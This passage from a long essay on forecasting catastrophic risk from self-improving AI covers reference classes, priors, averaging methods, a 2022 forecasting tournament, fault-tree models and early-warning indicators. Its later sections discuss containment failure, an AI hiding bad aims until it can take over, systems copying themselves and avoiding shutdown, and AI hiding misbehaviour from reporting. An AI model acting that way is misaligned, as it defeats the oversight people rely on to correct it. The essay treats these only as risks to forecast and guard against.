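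The absence of human extinctions from the historical record is also subject to the selection effect. A forecaster can reduce this effect by counting smaller disasters, such as the death of 1% of humanity, which would leave plenty of people to record them. According to Steinhardt, no new technology has caused a disaster of that size either, so the formulas still apply, and a count of zero is stronger evidence than it is for extinctions.

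### Davidson's semi-informative priors

A more disciplined approach is to choose the starting assumption openly and defend it. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) does this to forecast when AGI will arrive, defining AGI as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person, at no greater cost. The method would also work for forecasting a catastrophe.

Tom Davidson's "Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines" first applies Laplace's rule. AI research began in earnest in 1956, so by the end of 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI. The rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. But it also implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. If each month counts as a separate attempt, the ten-year chance rises to 99%, although nothing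 about the research has changed.

Davidson replaces the rule with a family of rules that have four inputs:

1. the first-trial probability, which is the chance of success at the first attempt;
2. the number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate;
3. the date when serious attempts began;
4. the definition of an attempt, such as a year of research or a given increase in computing power.

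If the first-trial probability is 1/*N*, there have been *n* failures, and *v* is the number of virtual successes, then

chance at the next attempt = 1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

Laplace's rule sets *N* at 2 and *v* at 1, and the Jeffreys estimate uses the same *N* with *v* at one half. Davidson prefers an *N* of about 300 when each attempt is a year of research. With *v* at 1, the 64 failed years lower the yearly chance of AGI only from 1/300 to 1/364, which gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Decades of failure are therefore weak evidence against AGI for anyone who expected it to take centuries.

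Davidson uses reference classes to choose *N*. One class covers ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, which is an underestimate if the list leaves out projects that never succeeded. Another class covers technologies that transformed work and society, which have been rare enough to suggest a yearly chance below 1%. Davidson considers all these arguments fairly weak and thinks others could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

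The definition of an attempt matters because research has been growing. Davidson's central estimate for 2036 is 4% when he counts calendar years, 8% when he counts the work of researchers, and 15% when he counts computing power. He gives each version a weight of 30% and gives the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. After adjusting the weights for the failure to build AGI so far, he gets about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

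A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a post explaining the method, calls the method useless because research has no clear first attempt that anyone could give a sensible probability. Davidson partly answers this by choosing the first-trial probability to match a chance of success over a longer period, such as 10% in the first twenty years. The forecast then barely changes if someone divides those years into months, but the 10% is still a judgement.

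The method also deliberately excludes how close AI researchers seem to be to their goal. That was a large omission in 2021 and is a larger one now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. Davidson intends the result as a prior, which forecasters should update with this kind of evidence. In forecasting catastrophe, the main benefit of his framework is that it requires people to state what they would have believed before looking at the record. Two forecasters could then discover that they disagree about *N* and stop arguing about how many inventions to count.

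### Freitas-Groff's combined estimate

In 2023, Freitas-Groff combined several reference classes into one prior probability that superhuman AGI causes human extinction within fifty years of its arrival. For each class, he collected several figures and calculated two kinds of average.

| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Weight he gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly arrived intelligent or invasive species | 6.69% | 0.524% | most |
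| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.0054% | 0.00037% | second most |
| Threatening inventions of the past | 3.94% | 2.78% | much less |
| Serious defects in consumer products | 2.29% | 0.065% | much less |
| Incidents involving existing AI systems | 0.072% | 0.139% | much less |
| All classes combined | 3.75% | 0.032% | |

He had good reasons for giving the last two classes little weight. The product figures range from 58.5%, the share of car models that had a recall within fifty years, to a 2-in-10-billion chance of dying from defective meat. A recall is far less serious than a catastrophe, so it isn't clear which figure is relevant. For AI incidents, he fitted standard statistical curves to the number of deaths per incident and extended them to eight billion, but none of the curves passed a goodness-of-fit test.

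AGI belongs most obviously to the class of past inventions, but the estimate for that class comes from the Jeffreys formula. Freitas-Groff thinks this estimate should perhaps serve as an upper bound, since it leaves out everything else people know, including how long our species has survived.

He made a second set of estimates for takeover, meaning the share of humanity's resources that AGI would control. They average 16% or 26%, depending on the method, and he was surprised that they were so much higher than the extinction figures. But the averages combine classes that measure very different things. One class extrapolates how much work machines will do, and machines can do a third of the work in an economy while people still decide what they do. Another uses the share of resources that governments and companies hold, although people run those organisations. The takeover figures are therefore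 better evidence that AI could become very important than that people would lose control of it.

Freitas-Groff concludes that estimates of existential risk in the single digits or low double digits, in percent, are consistent with historical reference classes. He accepts that this leaves plenty of room for disagreement over which classes to use, but thinks it helps to see which ones a forecaster must rely on to reach a given number. To get a chance of extinction above about 50%, a forecaster has to rely almost entirely on what humans did to large animals.

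### Why the two averages differ a hundredfold

The combined figures of 3.75% and 0.032% come from the same data, averaged in two ways. The first is the arithmetic mean, which is the sum of the probabilities divided by how many there are. The second comes from converting each probability to odds (the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), taking the geometric mean of the odds, and converting the result back into a probability. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product.

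Suppose one reference class gives a risk of 10% and another gives 0.01%. The arithmetic mean is about 5%, while the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 0.33%. The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the larger estimate because the smaller one adds almost nothing to the total. The geometric mean gives equal weight to a thousandfold increase and a thousandfold decrease in the odds. If a third class gives a risk of one in a billion, the arithmetic mean falls only to 3.3%, while the geometric mean falls to 0.002%.

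The arithmetic mean is the right choice when the classes are rival descriptions of the world and each weight is the chance that its class is correct. If AI is equally likely to be like a new species, with a 10% risk, or like an asteroid, with a 0.01% risk, the laws of probability give a total risk of about 5%. The geometric mean makes more sense when several people or methods estimate the same quantity from similar information, and each is likely to be too high or too low by some factor. It stops one wild overestimate from determining the answer, though a wild underestimate can still do so. A single estimate of zero also makes the whole mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced each zero with the next-lowest figure.

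His classes look more like rival descriptions of AGI, such as a new species or an asteroid, than repeated measurements, so the arithmetic mean is easier to defend for combining them. Weights of 50% for species, 35% for known threats and 5% for each of the others give an arithmetic mean of 3.7% and a geometric mean of 0.038%, both close to his totals. Species account for about nine-tenths of the arithmetic mean, and leaving them out would reduce it to 0.6%. Leaving out known threats instead would raise the geometric mean twelvefold, to almost 0.5%.

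A forecaster could also use the geometric mean within each class and the arithmetic mean across them, which gives about 0.4% with the same weights. Anyone who reports a single combined figure should say which averaging method they used.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

All these estimates assume that the reasoning behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't:

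chance of disaster = (chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if the argument is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

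The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones do. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. One of the safety arguments for the Brookhaven collider took around thirty steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%, far above the upper limit the argument was meant to put on the collider's risk.

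"Probing the Improbable", a 2010 paper on estimating low-probability, high-stakes risks, distinguishes flaws in an estimate's calculation, model and theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 was far more powerful than predicted because its designers knew the relevant physics but left a reaction out of their model. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old using an inadequate theory, since nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet from within. Forecasts about self-modifying AI are most exposed to flaws in theory, because nobody has a well-tested theory of what such a system would do.

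The correction matters mainly for very small estimates. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Freitas-Groff's class of known extinction threats is irrelevant to AGI, and that the risk is 5% if so. The correction would then raise his 0.005% estimate a hundredfold, to 0.5%, but his overall estimate only from 3.75% to about 3.9%. For the same reason, someone who claims that catastrophe is 99.9% certain should lower that figure.

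Independent arguments can reduce the problem. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful machine near Geneva, used three arguments about black holes. The first was that any tiny black holes the collider made would evaporate. The second was that black holes that didn't evaporate would probably keep an electric charge, in which case those made by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. The third was that stable, uncharged black holes dangerous to the Earth would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails. Combining reference classes for AI seldom gives this kind of protection, because most of them share the assumption that AGI will behave like something already on record.

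### An illustrative forecast

This example of a complete forecast considers whether developers will build, by 2050, an AI system that outperforms people in all areas, and whether it will then cause human extinction within fifty years. The weights are invented to illustrate the method, so the result is not an estimate of the real risk.

1. Take three classes. For new species, use a 1-in-8 chance that the system affects people as humans affected large animals, half of whose species died out, which gives 6.25%. For threatening inventions, use the Jeffreys estimate with ten cases, which gives 4.5%. For known extinction threats, use 0.005%.
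2. Give the classes weights of 40%, 30% and 30%. The arithmetic mean is 3.9%.
3. Assume a 20% chance that none of the classes applies to such a system, and a 10% risk of extinction if so. The estimate rises to 5.1%.
4. Assume a 50% chance that developers build the system by 2050. The final figure is about 2.5%.

The next table changes one choice at a time and keeps everything else as it was.

| Change | Final estimate |
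|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Count eighty inventions instead of ten | 2.1% |
| Use 1 in 450 instead of 1 in 8 for species | 1.6% |
| Assume the system certainly affects people as humans affected large animals | 9.5% |
| Use the geometric mean of odds | 1.3% |
| Make no allowance for the classes failing | 1.9% |
| Assume a 50% risk if the classes fail | 6.5% |
| Assume a 10% chance that the system exists by 2050 | 0.5% |
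| Assume a 90% chance that it exists by 2050 | 4.6% |

The forecaster could report "about 2.5%, with a range from 0.5% to 10%", and list the choices that affect the result most, which in this example are the comparison with humans and the date of arrival. How inventions are counted hardly affects the result. But changing one choice at a time understates the uncertainty. Picking the lowest option at every step would give 0.007%, and picking the highest would give 24%. Nobody is likely to believe all the low options or all the high ones, but a person's choices often lean in the same direction.

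One percentage point of the final 2.5% estimate comes from allowing for the possibility that none of the reference classes applies. No historical record supports this allowance, which is a weakness, but omitting it would mean assuming that at least one of the classes certainly applies.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The method leaves so much to judgement that it makes sense to ask whose judgement has been good. The largest attempt to find out is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the tournament's two groups as experts on the various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accuracy on short-term questions. There were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. They made forecasts, then worked in teams, explained their reasoning and tried to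 change one another's minds.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to score forecasts about that year, so on long-term questions they rewarded participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say. This encourages participants to take the task seriously, but it may also encourage them to stay close to the consensus they expect.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to close this eightfold gap. The superforecasters thought disasters short of extinction were more likely, and put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, compared with 4% for a nuclear one.

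Neither group was a neutral sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The background material also listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%, which may have pulled some answers towards that number. The wording of such questions can also change the answers. In a survey of the general public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the organisers changed how they asked for it. Several participants also complained that others had put in little effort, with some giving an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

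Some of the short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 38 out of 172, on subjects including AI benchmarks, renewable energy and bioweapons. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts performed equally well overall.

The experts seem to have forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters, though both groups expected it to be slower than it was. According to a machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and the median expert expected $65 million. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, seems to have cost about $60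 million to train.

These results are a reason to trust the experts somewhat more about the pace of AI. But they are weaker evidence than the number of questions suggests, because unexpectedly fast progress would make many AI forecasts too low at once. The experts also thought these advances were unlikely, so their record is little evidence that they can predict AI well.

### The record of early AI predictions

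Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, noticed that many of the others regarded recent progress in AI as the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Their reference class was failed predictions about AI. Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources to see how bad that record was.

Some early predictions were very optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. It took forty. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. In a 1959 report that already predicted an intelligence explosion, Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 13 to 30 years. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years.

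But popular accounts of early AI forecasts exaggerate the hype. Simon is often quoted as predicting that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs. Minsky denied making the boldest of the predictions that a magazine attributed to him in 1970. Others were much more cautious. In 1960, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote that the period in which people and computers would think together, before machines could manage alone, might last ten years or five hundred.

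A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is a better guide to past AI predictions than famous quotations, because it includes people whose views were not memorable enough to be quoted. Asked when computers would reach adult human intelligence, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. By 2022, the first two groups, about 59% of the sample, had been proven wrong.

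Muehlhauser also finds that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973, because they had learned from the early failures. A second wave of excitement in the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. Experts have therefore not spent seventy years promising human-level AI in the near future. The surviving predictions are also not independent. About 70% of the forecasts in one widely used collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, or people whom a single interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

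This record also has a selection effect. A prediction that human-level AI will arrive within ten years can fail after ten years, while a prediction that it will take more than a century can't fail until it arrives. Until then, every settled prediction will have been too optimistic. The tournament's benchmark questions show the opposite pattern, because a forecast of slow progress fails as soon as a system reaches the score. A forecaster who uses only one of these records will conclude that people always overestimate AI or always underestimate it.

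### What accuracy about AI progress shows about catastrophe

A forecast of catastrophe combines forecasts of how capable AI will become and what capable AI will do. The tournament's settled AI questions have begun to test forecasts of capability, but none tests forecasts of what capable AI will do.

In a later survey, the superforecasters put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 0.225%. When the institute asked them to suppose that AGI or similarly transformative AI would exist by 2070, the figure rose to 1%. Their scepticism about progress therefore accounts for some of the difference between them and the experts. But even under that assumption, their estimate was only a third of the experts' 3%, and the experts had not been asked to assume that such AI would arrive.

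People who predicted benchmarks accurately may still be wrong about danger. An AI engineer can know how quickly test scores will rise without knowing much about how governments and armies respond to a threat. Superforecasters may know more about those responses, but their good record comes mostly from questions about politics and economics that had many precedents and closed within a year or two. The institute ran the tournament partly to learn whether short-term accuracy correlates with particular views about long-term risk. Even a strong correlation wouldn't prove those views right, since the accurate forecasters could all share a mistaken assumption about what happens after AGI.

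In a follow-up study published in 2024, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find out why. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group changed its estimate much. They were far closer on the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the worried group at 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such harm could happen.

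The participants also looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. Answers to such questions are still better evidence about the risk of losing control than another benchmark score, because they concern what a system could do if people tried to stop it.

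## Forecasting when no precedent fits

Estimates of the risk from self-modifying AI based on past cases can range from 0.005% to 50%, so a government might reasonably ask why it should use any of them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that it shouldn't. They object to governments restricting people on the basis of estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, for example by banning the open release of AI models, but they don't object to researchers or companies making such estimates.

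1. A government that limits people's freedom because of a probability must be able to justify that probability to people who doubt it.
2. Forecasters can justify a probability only from past frequencies, by deduction from a theory, or by their own judgement.
3. Past frequencies fail because no reference class is close enough to extinction by AI.
4. Deduction fails because nobody has a theory that predicts how AI and its governance will develop.
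5. Judgement fails because estimates differ enormously and no track record can show whose to trust.
6. Governments should therefore not base policy on these probabilities.

### Past frequencies

Narayanan and Kapoor treat the fit of a reference class as a matter of degree. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might change by 20% if it were based on a different set of past drivers, but it would still be accurate enough to set a premium. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. Tetlock noted that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. The choice is harder still for extinction by AI, which forecasters have compared with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, none of these shows whether people can build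 superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

Even when no reference class fits an event as a whole, forecasters can often find one for part of it. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have done any harm outside the companies. Such a record can't provide a probability of extinction, but it could show how often current systems exceed their instructions and how often safeguards stop them.

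Evidence about one step can also limit the estimate for the whole scenario. If a catastrophe requires several steps, it can't be more likely than the least likely of them. Suppose tests showed that AI systems escape a certain kind of containment at most 2% of the time. The chance of a catastrophe that requires such an escape would then be at most 2%, however likely the other steps were. But the tests would have to involve systems as capable as the one in the forecast.

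Even advocates of reference classes, such as Flyvbjerg and colleagues, accept that the method can miss unprecedented outcomes. Their correction formula, which moves an estimate towards the average for similar cases, helps to explain why. Suppose planners expect a railway to cost $4 billion, while similar railways cost $7 billion on average. If the correlation between such estimates and actual costs is 0.6, the corrected estimate is 7 + 0.6 × (4 − 7), or $5.2 billion. With no correlation, it would be $7 billion. Forecasts about self-modifying AI need a large correction because nobody has shown that they are reliable, but there is no class average to correct them towards.

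The lack of a precedent isn't evidence of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments don't worry much about alien invasions, which are also unprecedented. But people can ignore alien invasions because there is no known reason to expect one, whereas several companies are trying to build AI that can develop its successor.

### Theory

Scientists can calculate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact, which is unusual for an unprecedented disaster. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how much dust an impact would need to raise to ruin harvests worldwide. Similarly, physicists could calculate whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere because they knew the relevant laws. AI forecasters, by contrast, have to predict inventions and political decisions. Some estimate when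 AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this method far less reliable than asteroid physics, and it doesn't address loss of control.

Forecasters can use even an incomplete theory to decide what to measure. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a threshold for self-amplifying progress. The threshold is much like the condition that *r* must be above 1, and it doesn't depend on any particular level of intelligence. A measurement far below it would be a good reason to lower the estimated chance of an imminent explosion, though the threshold doesn't provide a probability of catastrophe.

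### Judgement and track records

When no precedent fits, forecasters rely on judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, estimates from the more worried AI experts were at least a hundred times as high as those from the less worried superforecasters. The written explanations relied mostly on speculation that anyone might offer.

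They also argue that a track record can't show who exaggerates rare dangers. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Under the Brier score, it would take about a trillion questions to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better score. Under the logarithmic score, another common rule, it would take about a hundred million.

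Those numbers are so large mainly because the forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects each of them separately. If both answered the same questions, roughly a hundred thousand would be enough, and only about a thousand of those would concern events rarer than 1%. Large exaggerations can be detected with even fewer questions. A forecaster who gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance should expect about three of them to happen. If each event really has a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none will happen, which would suggest that the forecaster's estimates were too high.

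We can therefore test whether forecasters exaggerate rare events, but a good record on floods and bankruptcies might not carry over to AI. This concern about carryover is the stronger part of the objection, and it has no complete answer.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Both biases are plausible, but they don't show whether the estimates are too high or too low overall. When the tournament's questions about AI progress were settled, both groups had underestimated that progress.

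### The probability implied by a refusal

A government that ignores every estimate still has to decide what to do. Suppose a precaution costs £100 million and would certainly prevent a disaster that costs £100 billion. It is financially worthwhile if the disaster has more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening. A ministry that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower, even if nobody there has named a figure. The ministry may have other reasons, such as doubts about whether the precaution would work or objections to restricting people. It should state those reasons, because a forecast of the risk would not resolve them.

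Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader replied that anyone who thinks the risk can't be estimated shouldn't be confident that a policy would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. The reader asked that the policies also help if the risk is high, which seems a fair addition. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against a costly ban that rests on a single estimate such as 3%, but much weaker against comparing policies across a range of estimates.

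Another reader raised a problem that affects every forecast of AI risk. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no equivalent baseline, because people build it, and companies try to make it controllable simply to have a product that works. Forecasters can address this by estimating each probability under a stated policy, such as the chance of catastrophe if companies keep testing their models as they do today. This is easier when the forecast is divided into steps, because most policies affect only one or two of them.

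### A small pathway model

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to analyze reactor accidents, to model the risk from a self-improving AI. In the model, a catastrophe happens only if six conditions all hold. Superintelligence through self-improvement must be possible, people must build a system that can start the process, and containment must fail. People must also fail to give the AI safe goals, it must not develop safe goals by itself, and nothing must deter it from acting on unsafe ones. The tree also shows different ways these conditions could come about. For example, the goals might be unsafe because nobody tried to make them safe, the theory was wrong, the code had an error, or an adversary interfered.

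Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities, since many of them were too uncertain. A smaller version with made-up numbers shows how the calculation works:

1. Developers create an AI system that can redesign itself by 2050: 50%.
2. If they create it, it takes off, meaning that repeated self-improvement carries it far beyond human ability: 40%.
3. If it takes off, containment fails: 50%.
4. If it takes off, its goals are unsafe: 40%.

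Safeguards fail completely only if the system both escapes containment and has unsafe goals. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. The chance of catastrophe by this route is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 4%.

The main use of such a model is to show where people disagree. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) applies the tree to the views of Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Bostrom thinks an AI with bad aims might hide them until it is strong enough to take over. Goertzel expects it to reveal them before then, because keeping up a web of lies is difficult.

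| Condition | Bostrom's view | Goertzel's view |
|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 60% | 50% |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 90% | 40% |
| The AI doesn't develop safe goals by itself | 95% | 50% |
| Catastrophe, if the other three conditions hold | 51% | 10% |

Nearly all of the fivefold difference comes from the two rows about goals, so more research on containment would do little to narrow it. Baum and colleagues chose the numbers themselves, with little effort, to illustrate the method. They weighted each position by how plausible they found it and got about 25%, but they caution that other views could lead to almost any figure from 0 to 100%.

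### Dependent steps and missing routes

As with the reactor study, multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the wrong answer when one cause affects several steps. In the small model, containment and goals both depend on how fast the system takes off. Barrett and Baum note that people can train an AI towards safe goals during takeoff only if takeoff is slow. Suppose half of takeoffs are fast, and that in those there is an 80% chance that containment fails and a 70% chance that goals are unsafe. In the slow half, the chances are 20% and 10%. The averages are still 50% and 40%, but the chance that both safeguards fail is the average of 56% and 2%, or 29%, rather than 20%. The total rises from 4% to 5.8%, although none of the four original figures has changed.

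If a forecaster knows nothing about how the two failures are related, the total could be anywhere from 0% to 8%. It is 0% if systems with unsafe goals never escape and 8% if they always do.

Precautions can create dependence too. Baum and colleagues point out that strict confinement makes escape less likely but may keep an AI from learning human values by limiting its contact with people. If confinement cut the chance of escape from 50% to 30% but raised the chance of unsafe goals from 40% to 70%, the chance of both would rise from 20% to 21%.

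An expert's opinions about different steps are often related as well. Someone who trusts Bostrom and Goertzel equally gets 26% by averaging their figures for each step and then multiplying, but 31% by multiplying each expert's figures first and then averaging the two results. The higher figure is correct if one of them must be right about every step.

A forecaster also has to know how the safeguards combine. Suppose two safety measures each fail 30% of the time, independently. If either is enough to prevent a disaster, a disaster requires both to fail, which happens 9% of the time. If both are necessary, a disaster occurs when at least one fails, which happens 51% of the time. Barrett and Baum were unsure which case applied to some safety measures, so they labeled those junctions "AND/OR?".

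Missing routes make the total too low. The small model leaves out systems that escape and do serious harm without taking off. If that happens in 3% of the cases where developers create a system and it doesn't take off, it adds 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.03, or 0.9 percentage points, to the total. Barrett and Baum include an "other" branch at many points for routes nobody has thought of. Its probability is a guess, but omitting the branch is equivalent to assigning it a probability of zero.

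The framing of the question can have an even larger effect. If catastrophe requires ten independent failures, each with an 80% chance, the chance of catastrophe is 11%. If safety requires ten independent successes, each with an 80% chance, the chance of catastrophe is 89%. Each item in either list can look reasonable on its own, so a forecaster should do the calculation both ways and explain any large gap between the results.

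### Ranges instead of single figures

A forecaster who can't defend a single probability can give a range, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. Each end should be defensible on the available evidence. In the small model, the ranges might be 30% to 80% for creating the system, 10% to 60% for takeoff, and 5% to 40% for the failure of both safeguards. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.15%, and multiplying the high ends gives 19%.

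Reporting this range, rather than only the 4% figure, helps readers decide whether to do more research. Research is worth much more when the risk could easily be 0.15% or 19% than when the 4% estimate is well tested. The range is also enough to decide on some precautions, such as accepting one that is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 0.1% or rejecting one that needs a risk above 25%. If a precaution is worthwhile only above 5%, the range doesn't show whether to take it, and the forecaster should say so.

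A forecaster who picks the middle of a range still has to choose how to calculate it. The arithmetic mean of 0.15% and 19% is nearly 10%, while the geometric mean is 1.7%. A cautious forecaster can also make a range useless by widening it until it runs from 0% to 100%. To prevent this, the forecaster should state the evidence for each end and what finding would move it.

### Indicators chosen in advance

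Forecasters can gradually replace distant historical analogies with direct measurements of AI research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes a lack of real-time indicators that would give early warning of rapid gains, and proposes tracking AI's share of research tasks together with the overall pace of progress. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists fourteen possible measures, including how researchers spend their time and how companies divide their computing power. It recommends using several at once because no single measure is reliable.

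An indicator should measure the feedback loop itself. Metaculus, a forecasting website, put the chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040 at 96%, but its definition of a match depended on graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy. The share of research that AI leads measures the loop more directly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that Anthropic put this share at 26% in August 2026. But a high share doesn't show whether each improvement makes the next one easier to find.

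The forecaster should write down the measure, the date, who will collect the data, and which results would favour which precedent. Otherwise almost any result can seem to confirm what people already believed. A plan for the speed question might look like this.

| Indicator | Reading that favours earlier loops, such as chip design | Reading that favours self-sustaining acceleration | Main weakness |
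|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed for a fixed test score | Falls faster for a year, then at the old rate | Falls faster every year, with chip supply growing no faster | Developers may train for the test |
| Time between generations of models | Stays about the same | Keeps shrinking | Companies may release smaller updates more often |
| Time researchers spend repairing AI's work | Stays high as they use AI more | Falls close to zero | People may have stopped checking |

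In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord wants companies to report the generation time. The time between generations of models is a rough proxy for it.

Forecasters need separate indicators of how well people can control AI systems. Chan and colleagues suggest counting the systems' attempts to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour, and measuring how many defects remain in AI-generated work after a given level of review. If both rates fall and stay low as the systems become more capable, that would support using ordinary machines that people learned to make safe as the precedent. If new kinds of problems keep appearing as developers fix the old ones, a hazard that adapts to defences is the better precedent. A fall in reported incidents could also mean that the systems have become better at hiding them.

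### A worked update

Suppose the forecaster starts with the small model's 40% chance that a self-redesigning system would take off. The chosen indicator is whether, over the next year, the computing power needed for a fixed test score falls at least one and a half times as fast as before, with chip supply growing no faster. Before seeing any data, the forecaster writes down a 60% likelihood of this result if such a system would take off and a 15% likelihood if it wouldn't. Like the other figures in the model, these likelihoods are made up.

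1. Convert 40% to odds, which gives 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.67.
2. Divide the likelihoods. A positive reading is 0.60 ÷ 0.15, or 4 times, as likely if takeoff would happen.
3. Multiply the odds by 4, which gives 2.67, and convert back to a probability of 73%.

With the other steps unchanged, the estimated risk of catastrophe rises from 4% to 7.3%. A negative reading instead multiplies the odds by 0.40 ÷ 0.85, which lowers the chance of takeoff to 24% and the risk to 2.4%.

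A sceptic who thinks such readings are common even in loops that fade might put their likelihood at 45% if takeoff follows and 30% if the loop fades. The same positive result would then raise the chance of takeoff only to 50%. If both people write down their likelihoods before seeing the result, they can find this disagreement before either knows whom it will benefit.

Updating also works with a range. If the starting range for takeoff is 10% to 60%, a positive reading moves it to between 31% and 86% under the original likelihoods. The range is still wide, but its high end is now less than three times its low end, down from six times.

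The easiest mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the time between generations of models also shrinks, and the forecaster considers this three times as likely if takeoff is going to happen as if it is not. Updating again, by multiplying the odds by three, would raise the chance of takeoff from 73% to 89%. But if one new training method caused both changes, the second adds little evidence, and the estimate should stay close to 73%.

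### Decision rules without a precise probability

Some decision rules don't require probabilities. Minimax regret, for example, means measuring how far each policy falls short of the best available policy in each situation, then choosing the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. The losses here are again made up.

| Policy | Cost if self-improving AI stays under control | Cost if it doesn't | Largest regret |
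|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 700 |
| Require reporting and prepare to pause | 10 | 400 | 100 |
| Ban development | 300 | 300 | 300 |

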